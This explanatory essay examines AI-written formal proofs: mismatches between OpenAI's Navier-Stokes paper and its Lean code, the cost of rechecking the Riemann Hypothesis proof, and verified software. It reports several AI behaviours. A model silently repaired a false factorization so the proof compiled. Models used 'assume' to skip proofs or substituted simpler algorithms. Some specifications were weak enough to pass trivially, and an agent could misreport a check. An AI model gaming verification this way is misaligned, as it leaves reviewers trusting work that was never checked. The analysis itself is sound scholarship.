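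Inequality (10.19), a step towards this, limits the effect of the pressure difference between the two flows. In the paper, the limit depends on the size of *w*. In the Lean code it also depends on how steeply *w* varies, and the paper's limit does not follow from it. The paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact about the same operation and an extra derivative. This is probably because Lean doesn't accept a citation without a proof, which makes an easily proved fact more attractive. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds only at "almost every" moment.

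A correct Lean proof of uniqueness shows that *w* is zero. The left side of (10.19) is then zero too, so the inequality is trivially true even if the paper's derivation of it is nonsense. But the paper needs that derivation, because it uses the inequality to prove that *w* is zero.

The team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice that the versions differed, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. GPT-6 Astra described each of the two discrepancies in just over three minutes, though the team had told it which passage to examine. Bastounis and colleagues suspect there are more. They also expect substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but they have examined that proof only preliminarily.

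### How a wrong proof becomes a correct one

Both versions of Lemma 8.6 are correct, so the mismatch does no obvious harm. Bastounis and colleagues also constructed a small example in which the written proof is wrong. The theorem is that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1.

The written proof wrongly claims that the polynomial equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative for these values of *x*. Both claims fail at *x* = 0, where the polynomial is 1 but the claimed product is −1, and the factor *x* − 1 is negative. The theorem is still true because the correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), where the square is never negative and *x* + 1 is nonnegative when *x* ≥ −1.

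The team gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factorization. A proof of this kind can be very short:

```
example (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The second line states the factorization, and the tactic `ring` proves it by expanding both sides. The last line proves that a square times a nonnegative number is nonnegative. If the model had kept the written factorization, `(x - 1) * (x + 1)^2`, `ring` would have failed and exposed the mistake, but the model corrected it before Lean checked the proof. Someone who saw only the written proof and heard that the Lean version compiles would reasonably have concluded that the written proof was correct.

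The cause is the way AI systems produce such translations. The system starts with a formal statement of the theorem and a written proof. It drafts a Lean proof, using the written one as a guide, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Lean accepts any valid proof of the statement, and no step checks whether the accepted proof still follows the written one. In another of the team's examples, the model replaced the written proof's argument with a simpler one even though the written proof was correct.

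If the written proof contains a false step, a faithful translation will never compile, so the loop can succeed only if the system departs from the text. The worse the written proof is, the more the system has to change, but Lean's final message is the same however much it changed.

Translating the finished Lean proof back into English might produce a better paper, but it would not repair the original. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would also have to check that the new English matches the code.

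### Which conclusions does the Lean code support?

The Lean code gives different degrees of support to three conclusions a reader of OpenAI's release might want to draw: that the theorem is proved, that the written argument is correct, and that the lemmas in the paper are safe to reuse.

A formal proof strongly supports the claim that the theorem is proved, provided that the formal statement is right, the proof uses only acceptable axioms, and sound checkers accept it. OpenAI supplies instructions for checking the code with comparator. Bastounis and colleagues don't contest this conclusion, and write that the code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct".

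The code is only indirect evidence that the written argument is correct. Finding the proof took thousands of agents running on a stronger model, while Astra formalized it in just 17 hours. If the paper's overall plan had been hopeless, Astra would have had to solve a Millennium Prize problem by itself in that time. It much more likely took most of the plan from the paper. That is good reason to think the plan works, but not that each of the 166 pages is right, since Astra could have repaired a faulty step as easily as it repaired the factorization. This evidence will also get weaker as models improve, because they will be able to repair bigger mistakes.

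The third conclusion matters because mathematicians often reuse the steps of a proof more than the final theorem, and they have already begun to do so here. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) refers readers especially to two sections and three appendices of OpenAI's paper. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* cites individual equations and the proof of a lemma from the same paper, but it proves its own results for any flow with certain assumed properties. Those results would still hold if OpenAI's paper contained a mistake, though OpenAI's flow might then lack those properties.

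An author who wants to rely on Lean for Lemma 8.6 can use the bound with *m* + 5 derivatives, but not the one with *m* + 4. A lemma has formal support only in the form in which it appears in the code. OpenAI could extend that support with little work by writing the paper's important lemmas as formal statements and adding them to the list of theorems that comparator checks. Lemma 8.6 as printed would need a new Lean proof, which should be easy because the calculation is short. The lemmas would then be safe to cite, but someone would still need to check the printed arguments for them.

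### What OpenAI replied

Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Reed reports that Hansen repeated this to the press and added that both versions might well be solutions. Hansen's co-author Fabian Circelli said more bluntly, "This formalisation process is trying to replace peer review."

OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy, Deutschlandfunk Nova reports. The company also said that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. That may be true, and it would not be a mathematical problem, but readers would lose the main reason to trust the paper without reading it. Lean would have checked only one of the proofs, and the 166-page paper would be an ordinary informal proof that needs graders like any other.

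The reply is also somewhat at odds with OpenAI's description of the code as containing "formalizations of the results presented in" the paper. This description is accurate if "results" means the main theorems. But a reader could easily take it to include Lemma 8.6, which is also a result in the paper, and OpenAI's description doesn't mention that the arguments differ.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported in late September that mathematicians believed OpenAI's paper was technically correct, though hard to learn from. Quanta Magazine had reported at the time of the announcement that the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By mid-October, several groups of experts working through the paper thought that it took a different approach, according to IT之家's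 *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*. One of these experts, Gonzalo Cao-Labora, suggested that OpenAI may have published the proof before understanding it. Running the Lean code again could not have revealed the difference in approach, because the kernel doesn't compare a proof's ideas with earlier work.

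## What does each kind of checking cost, and what is left for people to do?

Formal proofs used to take so much labour that hardly any mathematicians wrote them. The QED manifesto, a 1993 call to put all of mathematics into a computer-checked library, optimistically claimed that experts could check mathematics within ten times the time a skilled mathematician needs to write it out. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* quotes this claim. People who did the work usually gave higher estimates. In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated 40 hours for one page of an undergraduate textbook, according to Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes two later estimates. In 2008 Thomas Hales also estimated a week per page, or $150 at an outsourced wage. In 2014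 Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison thought an expert could formalize half a page to a page in a long, uninterrupted day. Floris van Doorn told Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that a one-page textbook proof takes several days or even weeks, even when the library already has all the definitions.

Another measure is the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the prose it formalizes. Wiedijk compressed both texts first, so that long names and blank space wouldn't count, and found a factor of about four in his examples. The factor can be higher for large research proofs. Feit and Thompson's 1963 proof of the odd-order theorem, a result about finite symmetry, is 255 pages long, and the formal proof has more than 150,000 lines. At 50 lines to a page, that is 3,000 pages, a factor of about 12.

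Bernstein warns that line counts are a poor measure of effort. One of his formal proofs has 2,150 lines and another has 9,951, yet he spent only a few weeks per paper on the formal work. The rest of the work on his four papers took about a year. He thinks many authors could spare the time for formal proofs, since they already understand their own proofs. But two of his other papers have no formal proofs, because he would first have to add the background mathematics to a library, which he expects would take a few months for each paper.

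### What AI translation costs

Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem needed very little human labour and has a very large de Bruijn factor, the ratio of formal to informal proof length. Andrew Wiles's proof takes up 129 pages. The Lean version has 13.4 million lines, or 268,000 pages at 50 lines each, which gives a factor of about 2,000. This overstates the difference, because the Lean code also proves the results that Wiles cites. In *FLT* (Xena, 2026), Kevin Buzzard describes thousands of pages of literature. If it runs to 5,000 pages, the factor is about 54.

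Claude's agents worked in parallel for 11 days with only occasional high-level guidance from people. They proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. They followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument. Their version works only for prime exponents of 17 and above, but other people had already formalized a proof for the smaller ones.

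Buzzard has a grant of £1 million over five years for his own formalization of the theorem, and he wondered whether Anthropic had spent more. *Claude формализовал доказательство Великой теоремы Ферма за 11 дней* (2026) reports that the project used about six billion output tokens (the units of text that a model generates). NPR estimated from OpenAI's public prices that the 130 billion output tokens OpenAI used to find its Navier–Stokes proof cost $6–10 million. At the same rate, six billion would cost roughly $300,000 to $500,000, well under Buzzard's grant. This estimate is rough because it applies one company's prices to another's model. It is also unclear whether the six billion includes Anthropic's earlier failed attempts, which supplied about 7 per cent of the final proof's substantive lines.

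Cook compares the 17 hours that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof took with an old rule that formalizing a textbook page takes 40 hours. He guesses that a page of research takes 20 times as long, so the 166-page paper would have needed 132,800 person-hours, and he concludes that the cost has fallen by "four orders of magnitude". That conclusion is too strong, because without the guessed factor of 20 the total is 6,640 hours. He also compares paid human labour with elapsed time, which leaves out an unknown amount of computing. The Lean code also departs from the paper in places, so it is not a page-by-page formalization. Still, 6,640 hours is more than three years of full-time work for an expert, so the saving in human labour is very large.

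### What it costs to check a proof again

Once a formal proof exists, other people can recheck it with little effort. The largest test so far is Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which has 17 million lines of Lean. Andrew Sutherland recorded his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo describes his own in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* compares the two versions' compile times.

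| Task | Time | Machine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile the original proof | 21 hours | High-end rented server | ITHome |
| Check its exported proof with nanoda | 28 minutes | 80 threads | Sutherland |
| Check its exported proof with con-leche | 3 minutes 15 seconds | 64 threads | Sutherland |
| Compile the short proof | 1 to 2 hours | Ordinary 12-core computer | ITHome |
| Compare the short proof's statements and run six kernels | 5 hours | University cluster | Rubinstein |

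Compiling the original is by far the slowest step, but most readers can skip it because Sutherland published the exported Riemann Hypothesis proof. It unpacks to 62 gigabytes, and anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can run comparator on it. Renting such a computer to recheck the proof costs very little.

The rewrite also shows that the length of an AI-written formal proof can reveal very little about the theorem. Sernau's version is more than 200 times shorter than the original. Volunteers had tried deleting code that the final theorems never used, but this removed only about 8 per cent, and the result didn't compile. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it, and then repackaged it. Some parts needed new arguments.

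### What it costs to check prose

The time spent checking prose proofs is harder to estimate, because nobody keeps good records of referees' hours. The delays are easier to see. Papers commonly wait a year or more between submission and acceptance at leading mathematics journals. After Wiles announced his proof in 1993, reviewers found a gap that took him about another year to repair. Bernstein complains that referees cause "random, often annoyingly large, slowdowns", which gives authors who need publications a reason to lighten the referee's load. He quotes N. G. de Bruijn's 1991 suggestion that referees who have a computer-checked proof could ignore correctness and concentrate on whether the paper is interesting and new.

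AI-written papers greatly increase this load. If a specialist spent a 40-hour week checking each of the roughly 400 papers that OpenAI released without Lean code, the total would be 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. First Proof's second round needed 30 experts to grade 39 proofs. At that ratio, the 400 papers would need about 300 experts, and possibly more, because many research papers are longer than an answer to a test question.

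Informal proofs also need referees who know the particular research area. According to Spektrum, some areas have fewer than a dozen active mathematicians. In 2020 Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked the formalization community to check one of his proofs because nobody else knew the area well enough. If several AI-written papers fall in such an area, the same few people must referee all of them or leave them unread. Lean proofs save the most expert time in these areas because checking their steps doesn't require a specialist.

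Each new careful reader of a prose proof needs about as many hours as the first. Most of the work in a formal proof is writing it. After that, anyone can check the proof with just a computer, though people still have to read the statement.

### How much of the Riemann proof must a person read?

Alpöge's main theorem is Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, two lines of Lean that Sutherland reproduces. Slightly rearranged to make it easier to read, the statement is:

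```
∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) →
  riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In English, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which the hypothesis always leaves out. The statement also excludes *s* = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, so Mathlib gives it a default one.

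The reader must also make sure that `riemannZeta` really is the zeta function. Mathlib defines it through a chain of other definitions, but there is a shortcut. Mathlib also contains these two theorems:

```
theorem zeta_eq_tsum_one_div_nat_add_one_cpow {s : ℂ} (hs : 1 < re s) :
    riemannZeta s = ∑' n : ℕ, 1 / (n + 1 : ℂ) ^ s
theorem differentiableAt_riemannZeta {s : ℂ} (hs' : s ≠ 1) :
    DifferentiableAt ℂ riemannZeta s
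```

The first theorem gives the usual formula, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, wherever the real part of *s* is greater than 1. The second shows that the function has a derivative everywhere except possibly at 1. A standard result in complex analysis shows that only one function has both properties, so a reader who trusts these theorems can ignore the chain of definitions. The reader then has six lines to read, two for the hypothesis and four for the theorems, compared with 17 million lines in the proof.

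The count of six lines is low because it takes for granted Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers, powers, infinite sums and derivatives. Someone who didn't trust any of those definitions would have much more to check. The file that con-leche compared with the proof contains 51,692 declarations, made up of five theorem statements and everything they depend on. But thousands of other theorems use the same basic definitions, so a serious mistake in one of these definitions would probably have shown up by now. The six-line estimate is reasonable for a number theorist who knows Lean, and they could finish in an hour. Checking the classification of finite simple groups, which has 5,600 lines of definitions, is far more work.

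### Who checked it, and where it stands

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) credits unnamed "experts in Lean and number theory" with vetting the statement, but Loeffler and Stoll had described it in a journal the year before. Rubinstein also published an explanation of why all five of Alpöge's theorems, which extend to a family of related functions, have the intended meaning.

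Sutherland's page records that nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche had accepted the proof by the evening of the announcement. Lean's official kernel had rechecked every compiled file by then but had not finished checking the export. The next day's joint statement listed the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. ITHome reports that volunteers also ran two other kernels, one written in C# and the other in Java. On five files, lean4lean ran out of its allotted steps, but it accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support one type in the proof, but a newer version of con-leche gave one.

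Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Claude helped check a proof it had helped write. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* answers the general worry about circularity by pointing out that Lean's checker is a very different kind of program from an AI model. This is true of the kernels, but an agent could still set up a check badly or misreport the result. Sutherland published his logs and the exported files, and Rubinstein published his scripts. Dozens of other people got the same export, so a misreported result would have been hard to hide.

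By early December 2026 nobody had found a serious error, and six kernels had accepted the short version. Written proofs were far behind. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge said the widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages for a written proof had been a joke, and that the Lean was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a short derivation, also leaves out a key arithmetic bound. Two much longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, relied heavily on AI, and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that no independent person has fully reviewed them.

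The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't recognised the problem as solved. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute wrote these rules for proofs that people read, and it isn't obvious how they apply to one that only machines have checked in full so far.

### Can an unread proof be a good reason for belief?

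In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a proof alone doesn't make mathematicians believe a theorem. Mathematicians come to believe it if it holds up as the author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people restate it, simplify it and use it in their own work. Their target was the effort to prove computer programs correct. They thought such proofs would be so long and dull that nobody would read them, so this social process would never start, and checking by machine could not replace it.

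They supported this with a story about two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Opinion turned against the Japanese proof only after a third group reached the American result by another route. The story illustrates how belief spreads, but also how badly reading can work as a check. A sound proof assistant would have rejected at least one of the two proofs, provided that both groups had stated the same problem.

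Part of their case depended on the effort that formal proofs require. Bernstein quotes their remark that for almost all theorems no formal deduction "ever took place or ever will". AI translation makes this prediction look doubtful. The part about belief is harder to dismiss, because the Lean community declared full confidence in the Riemann proof within a day, without following its argument. But that confidence rested on more than one program's output. People had used Mathlib's definitions for years, several groups had written kernels and attacked one another's, and strangers compared their results. This too is a social process, but people examine the checker and the statement rather than the argument. It has an advantage over refereeing, because fixing a bug in a kernel makes every later check more reliable.

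In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases, which a computer then checked. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through all of it and confirm each step. Nobody could do that for this proof, so he concluded that belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment, namely running a computer.

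Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, who proves many theorems in the usual way and then begins to announce results with only an assurance that he has checked them. The other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko asked how trusting a computer differs from this. For formal proofs there is now a good answer, because readers can rerun the check with a program that somebody else wrote. But an AI company asks for the same trust that Simon got if it announces a theorem and withholds both the prose and the code, as OpenAI did with Yang–Mills theory for two weeks.

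Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people find out that they have one. He argued that a proof too long to read can still be valid, and that surveyability matters only because people used to check proofs by reading them. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), accepted that trust in a computer rests on experience, but denied that this was new. Anyone who relies on a long hand calculation trusts that a person added correctly, and that trust also rests on experience.

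The later history of the four-colour theorem supports these replies. Neil Robertson and three colleagues, who published a simpler proof in 1997, complained about both the original proof's use of a computer and the part meant to be checked by hand, which was so tedious that, as far as they knew, nobody had verified all of it. That part was one of the main reasons for doubt, though it should have been the safest if surveyability were essential. A proof assistant checked a full formal proof in 2005.

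A formal proof that nobody has read can be a very good reason to believe a theorem. Its strength depends on how reliable the checkers are and how easily people can confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The Riemann proof does unusually well on both, and it is hard to think of a prose proof of similar depth that deserved this much confidence after two weeks.

### What belief leaves out

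Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is. They knew most of this about Fermat's Last Theorem long before there was a formal proof. Buzzard was already 99.9 per cent sure the theorem was true, so in his view mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from Anthropic's work. The work mattered to him as evidence of what AI systems can now formalize.

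The Navier–Stokes proof was checked before it was well understood. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that mathematicians seemed to agree that the proof was correct because the Lean code had compiled, but that the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands. In his view, it doesn't show which parts are important, which are routine, and how the main idea feeds into the rest. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, and that the problem "wasn't about only answering this problem". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same question because a deeper insight might yield new tools for studying fluids, and perhaps better models of turbulence, which the Lean check does not provide.

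Understanding why a theorem holds can also strengthen belief in it, because someone who understands it may notice that a definition is wrong or that the result conflicts with something else. This helps much more when the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions than it does for the Riemann Hypothesis, whose six-line statement has few places for a mistake.

A formal proof can make a long argument easier to explain. An author who writes up part of such an argument normally risks building on a step that turns out to be false. Rubinstein marks the inputs his guide takes from the Lean code, so he can explain them later with much less risk. He has already explained the basic idea, according to Root.cz. The proof constructs objects that must be divisible by very high powers, while other estimates limit how large they can be, and the conflict between these constraints eventually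 gives the exponent 1/2 in the hypothesis.

AI systems now help write explanations too, but only people can say whether an explanation has helped them. Buzzard still has to keep the other promises in his grant, which were to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a document in which people can explore the modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He doubts that Anthropic will create such a document, since it formalized an older proof and will probably regard its job as done.

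## How far does machine-checked proof carry over to software written by AI?

Most people who use software don't need the understanding that mathematicians want from a proof. Someone who compresses a file wants to get the same file back and rarely cares why the program works. So a proof nobody has read could give them most of what they need, as long as it proves the right property.

In software, the counterpart of a theorem is a specification, a formal statement of what a program is supposed to do. It usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which specifies what must be true of the output. A proof that the program meets its specification covers every input the precondition allows, not just the ones somebody tested.

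### A sorting program that returns nothing

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which checks code against its specification. A first attempt at specifying a program that sorts a list might look like this:

```
predicate Ordered(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures Ordered(output)
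{
  output := [];
}
```

`seq<int>` is a list of whole numbers, and `ensures` introduces a postcondition. `Ordered` means that no number in the list is larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. Dafny accepts this useless program because an empty list has nothing out of order.

The specification should also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input:

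```
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

A multiset records how often each number occurs but not the order. If the input is 3, 1, 3, the output must now contain two 3s and one 1, and only 1, 3, 3 satisfies both postconditions. Dafny rejects the program that returns an empty list. If the new line compared ordinary sets, which ignore repeats, a program could still return 1, 3.

A program that really sorts needs a proof about its loop. Insertion sort, for example, takes numbers from the input one at a time and puts each in its proper place in a growing list. The author supplies an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. In this case, the invariant is that the growing list is ordered and contains exactly the numbers taken so far. The verifier checks that the invariant is true at the start, when the list is empty, and that each pass through the loop keeps it true.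 When the input runs out, the invariant gives both postconditions, for lists of every length.

Even the corrected specification leaves out speed. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlgoVeri* that bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy it, though bubble sort is far too slow for a list of a million names.

### What can AI systems prove?

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine AI models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model works from an informal description and nobody proves anything about the result. They used Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust). The tasks differed between languages, so Zhao and colleagues later wrote equivalent specifications of 77 textbook algorithms in all three.

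| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Zhao and colleagues counted a solution only if an AI judge agreed that it used the requested algorithm. Dafny accepted 55.8 per cent of Gemini's solutions, but only 40.3 per cent, the figure in the table, also passed the judge. Some of those the judge rejected used `assume`, a command that makes Dafny take a claim for granted, to avoid proving it. Others implemented a simpler algorithm than the task asked for.

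In the tests so far, people supplied the specification. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) also had models write their own, for 1,006 programming-contest problems in Verus. With one attempt at each task, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5 per cent of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2 per cent. Given the right code and specification, it found a proof for only 13.8 per cent. It did all three tasks together for 6.8 per cent. The proof rate rose to 48.5 per cent, on a sample of 200 problems, when the model could see the verifier's error messages and had up to ten rounds of repair.

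Finding proofs probably won't remain the main obstacle. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and AI systems have since written Lean proofs of theorems far harder than anything in a programming contest. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Given correct specifications for 500 real issues (bug reports and change requests) in Python projects, Claude Opus 4.8 produced both a working fix and a matching verified program for about 94 per cent of them.

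### How often is the specification inadequate?

Ma and colleagues also asked the same model to write the specifications itself, but it then fixed no more issues than it had without any. A panel of AI auditors passed only 56 per cent of the specifications it wrote. The most common fault, in 42.5 per cent of them, was leaving out part of the required behaviour. If a fix involves three functions and the specification covers only two, the proof will still succeed whatever the third does.

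Giving the model a correct specification raised the share of fixes that passed the projects' hidden tests from 85.0 to 95.1 per cent. But Ma and colleagues had used the developers' own fixes to prepare those specifications. Part of the gain came from showing the model where to look, since naming the relevant functions and files alone raised the share to 88.2 per cent. An ordinary user who wants a bug fixed has neither the developers' fix nor a list of the relevant functions and files.

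A specification can also be missing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method for producing Python programs via Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs on one benchmark, but 94.7 per cent of those had no postcondition. The method's instructions don't require one, so leaving it out wasn't cheating. Dafny still checked some things, such as that the programs eventually stop, but the 99.1 per cent acceptance rate is almost no evidence that they give the right answers.

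Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but 11.5 per cent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8 per cent on another. The likely cause is that some specifications are too weak, which the paper illustrates with a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, a program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still be verified. Faults in the tests or in the translation to Rust could also explain some of the failures.

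Preconditions can also be too strict. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes an AI-written specification that the verifier accepted despite two faults. The specification was for a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters and leaves other characters alone. Its precondition excluded valid inputs such as "+", so the proof didn't cover them. Its postcondition was too weak, because it allowed any capital letter as the answer for a lower-case one.

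Comparisons with human-written specifications suggest that such faults are common. *Path2Spec* (2026) examined 107 verified specifications from an earlier AI tool and found that 34.6 per cent were logically weaker than the human versions. Bursuc and colleagues checked a sample of successful solutions by hand. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that AI had translated badly from another language.

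If a model derives the specification from the finished code, the specification can repeat a mistake in the code, and the proof can still succeed. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this approach on 500 correct programs. The verifier proved 38 per cent of the well-formed specifications that models wrote from the code alone, but only 20 per cent of those they wrote from the requirement and the function's name and types. A specification that mostly restates the code is easy to prove. This was harmless in the test because the programs were correct.

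A better check is whether the specification rejects programs that are known to be wrong. A specification for sorting, for example, should reject a program that always returns an empty list. Ma and colleagues required that the code from before each fix fail to verify. Xie and colleagues ran postconditions on millions of wrong answers and found 60 incomplete postconditions that experts had already reviewed. One was for a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a list and returns −1 twice if the number isn't there. The draft postcondition also accepted −9 and −8.

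Tests also have gaps, so a proof against an imperfect specification may still be an improvement on testing. Ma and colleagues had AI auditors search for inputs on which the model's unaided fixes behaved differently from the developers' fixes. The success rate fell from 85.0 to 58.2 per cent. Nearly a third of the fixes that had passed every hidden test were therefore doubtful, though some of the differences may not have mattered to users.

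### Where has verified software failed?

lean-zip is a version of the widely used compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on it in April 2026 by fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of random or malformed inputs. The author gave Claude a copy without the theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't give up on learning that the code had proofs.

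Claude found no memory errors in the proved code in 105 million fuzzing runs. Fuzzing mainly detects crashes and memory errors, so this is weaker evidence that the output is always correct, but the theorem covers correctness. Claude found two faults outside the proved code.

The first fault was in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. If the stated size of a file's contents was several exabytes, the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The second was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. If *n* was the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed far more data to be written there. A 156-byte file could trigger this. Proving more theorems about lean-zip could have prevented the first fault but not the second, because Lean proofs assume that the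 runtime is correct.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in software written by people. They studied three verified systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven involved the "shim layer", the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. In more than eight months of looking, they found none in the protocols, the rules that keep the copies consistent, which are notoriously hard to get right. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, though those systems were larger and in everyday use.

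Most of the shim-layer bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. One system, Verdi, relied on a single network read to deliver a whole request, and it crashed when only part arrived. Verdi also erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. In another case, code from the proved part ran out of memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not cover memory use.

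One of the specification bugs led to a disagreement about what a system called IronFleet was supposed to guarantee. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet had code to ignore the duplicate. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this code by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification, even though a request to add one to a counter could now add two. The developers replied that they had not meant to prove that each request would be handled exactly once. The proof was valid either way, but someone who expected that guarantee could have lost data or counted a payment twice.

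The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with one of the best-known correctness proofs, publish a list of what their proof takes for granted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these assumptions:

- about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct (the figure is for ARM processors);
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state;
- the hardware works as documented, and nobody has tampered with it;
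- the processor's caches, which hold temporary copies of data, don't change how the kernel behaves;
- devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel;
- the developers have identified every condition needed for the kernel's own use of memory to be safe.

A separate proof that secrets don't leak also assumes that the hardware model includes every way information can escape. The developers know this is false because the model leaves out timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

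A list of assumptions like this leaves reviewers much less to check, because they can concentrate on a few specific parts instead of the whole kernel. The seL4 developers think these assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than a mistake in checking the proof.

### Why does a solver ask for more trust than a kernel?

Dafny turns the code and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a large program that searches for values that would make a formula true. For the sorting program, the formula amounts to the claim that some input produces an output that breaks a postcondition. If the solver reports that no values make the formula true, there is no such input, and Dafny accepts the program. It doesn't normally give the user a proof to check with another program.

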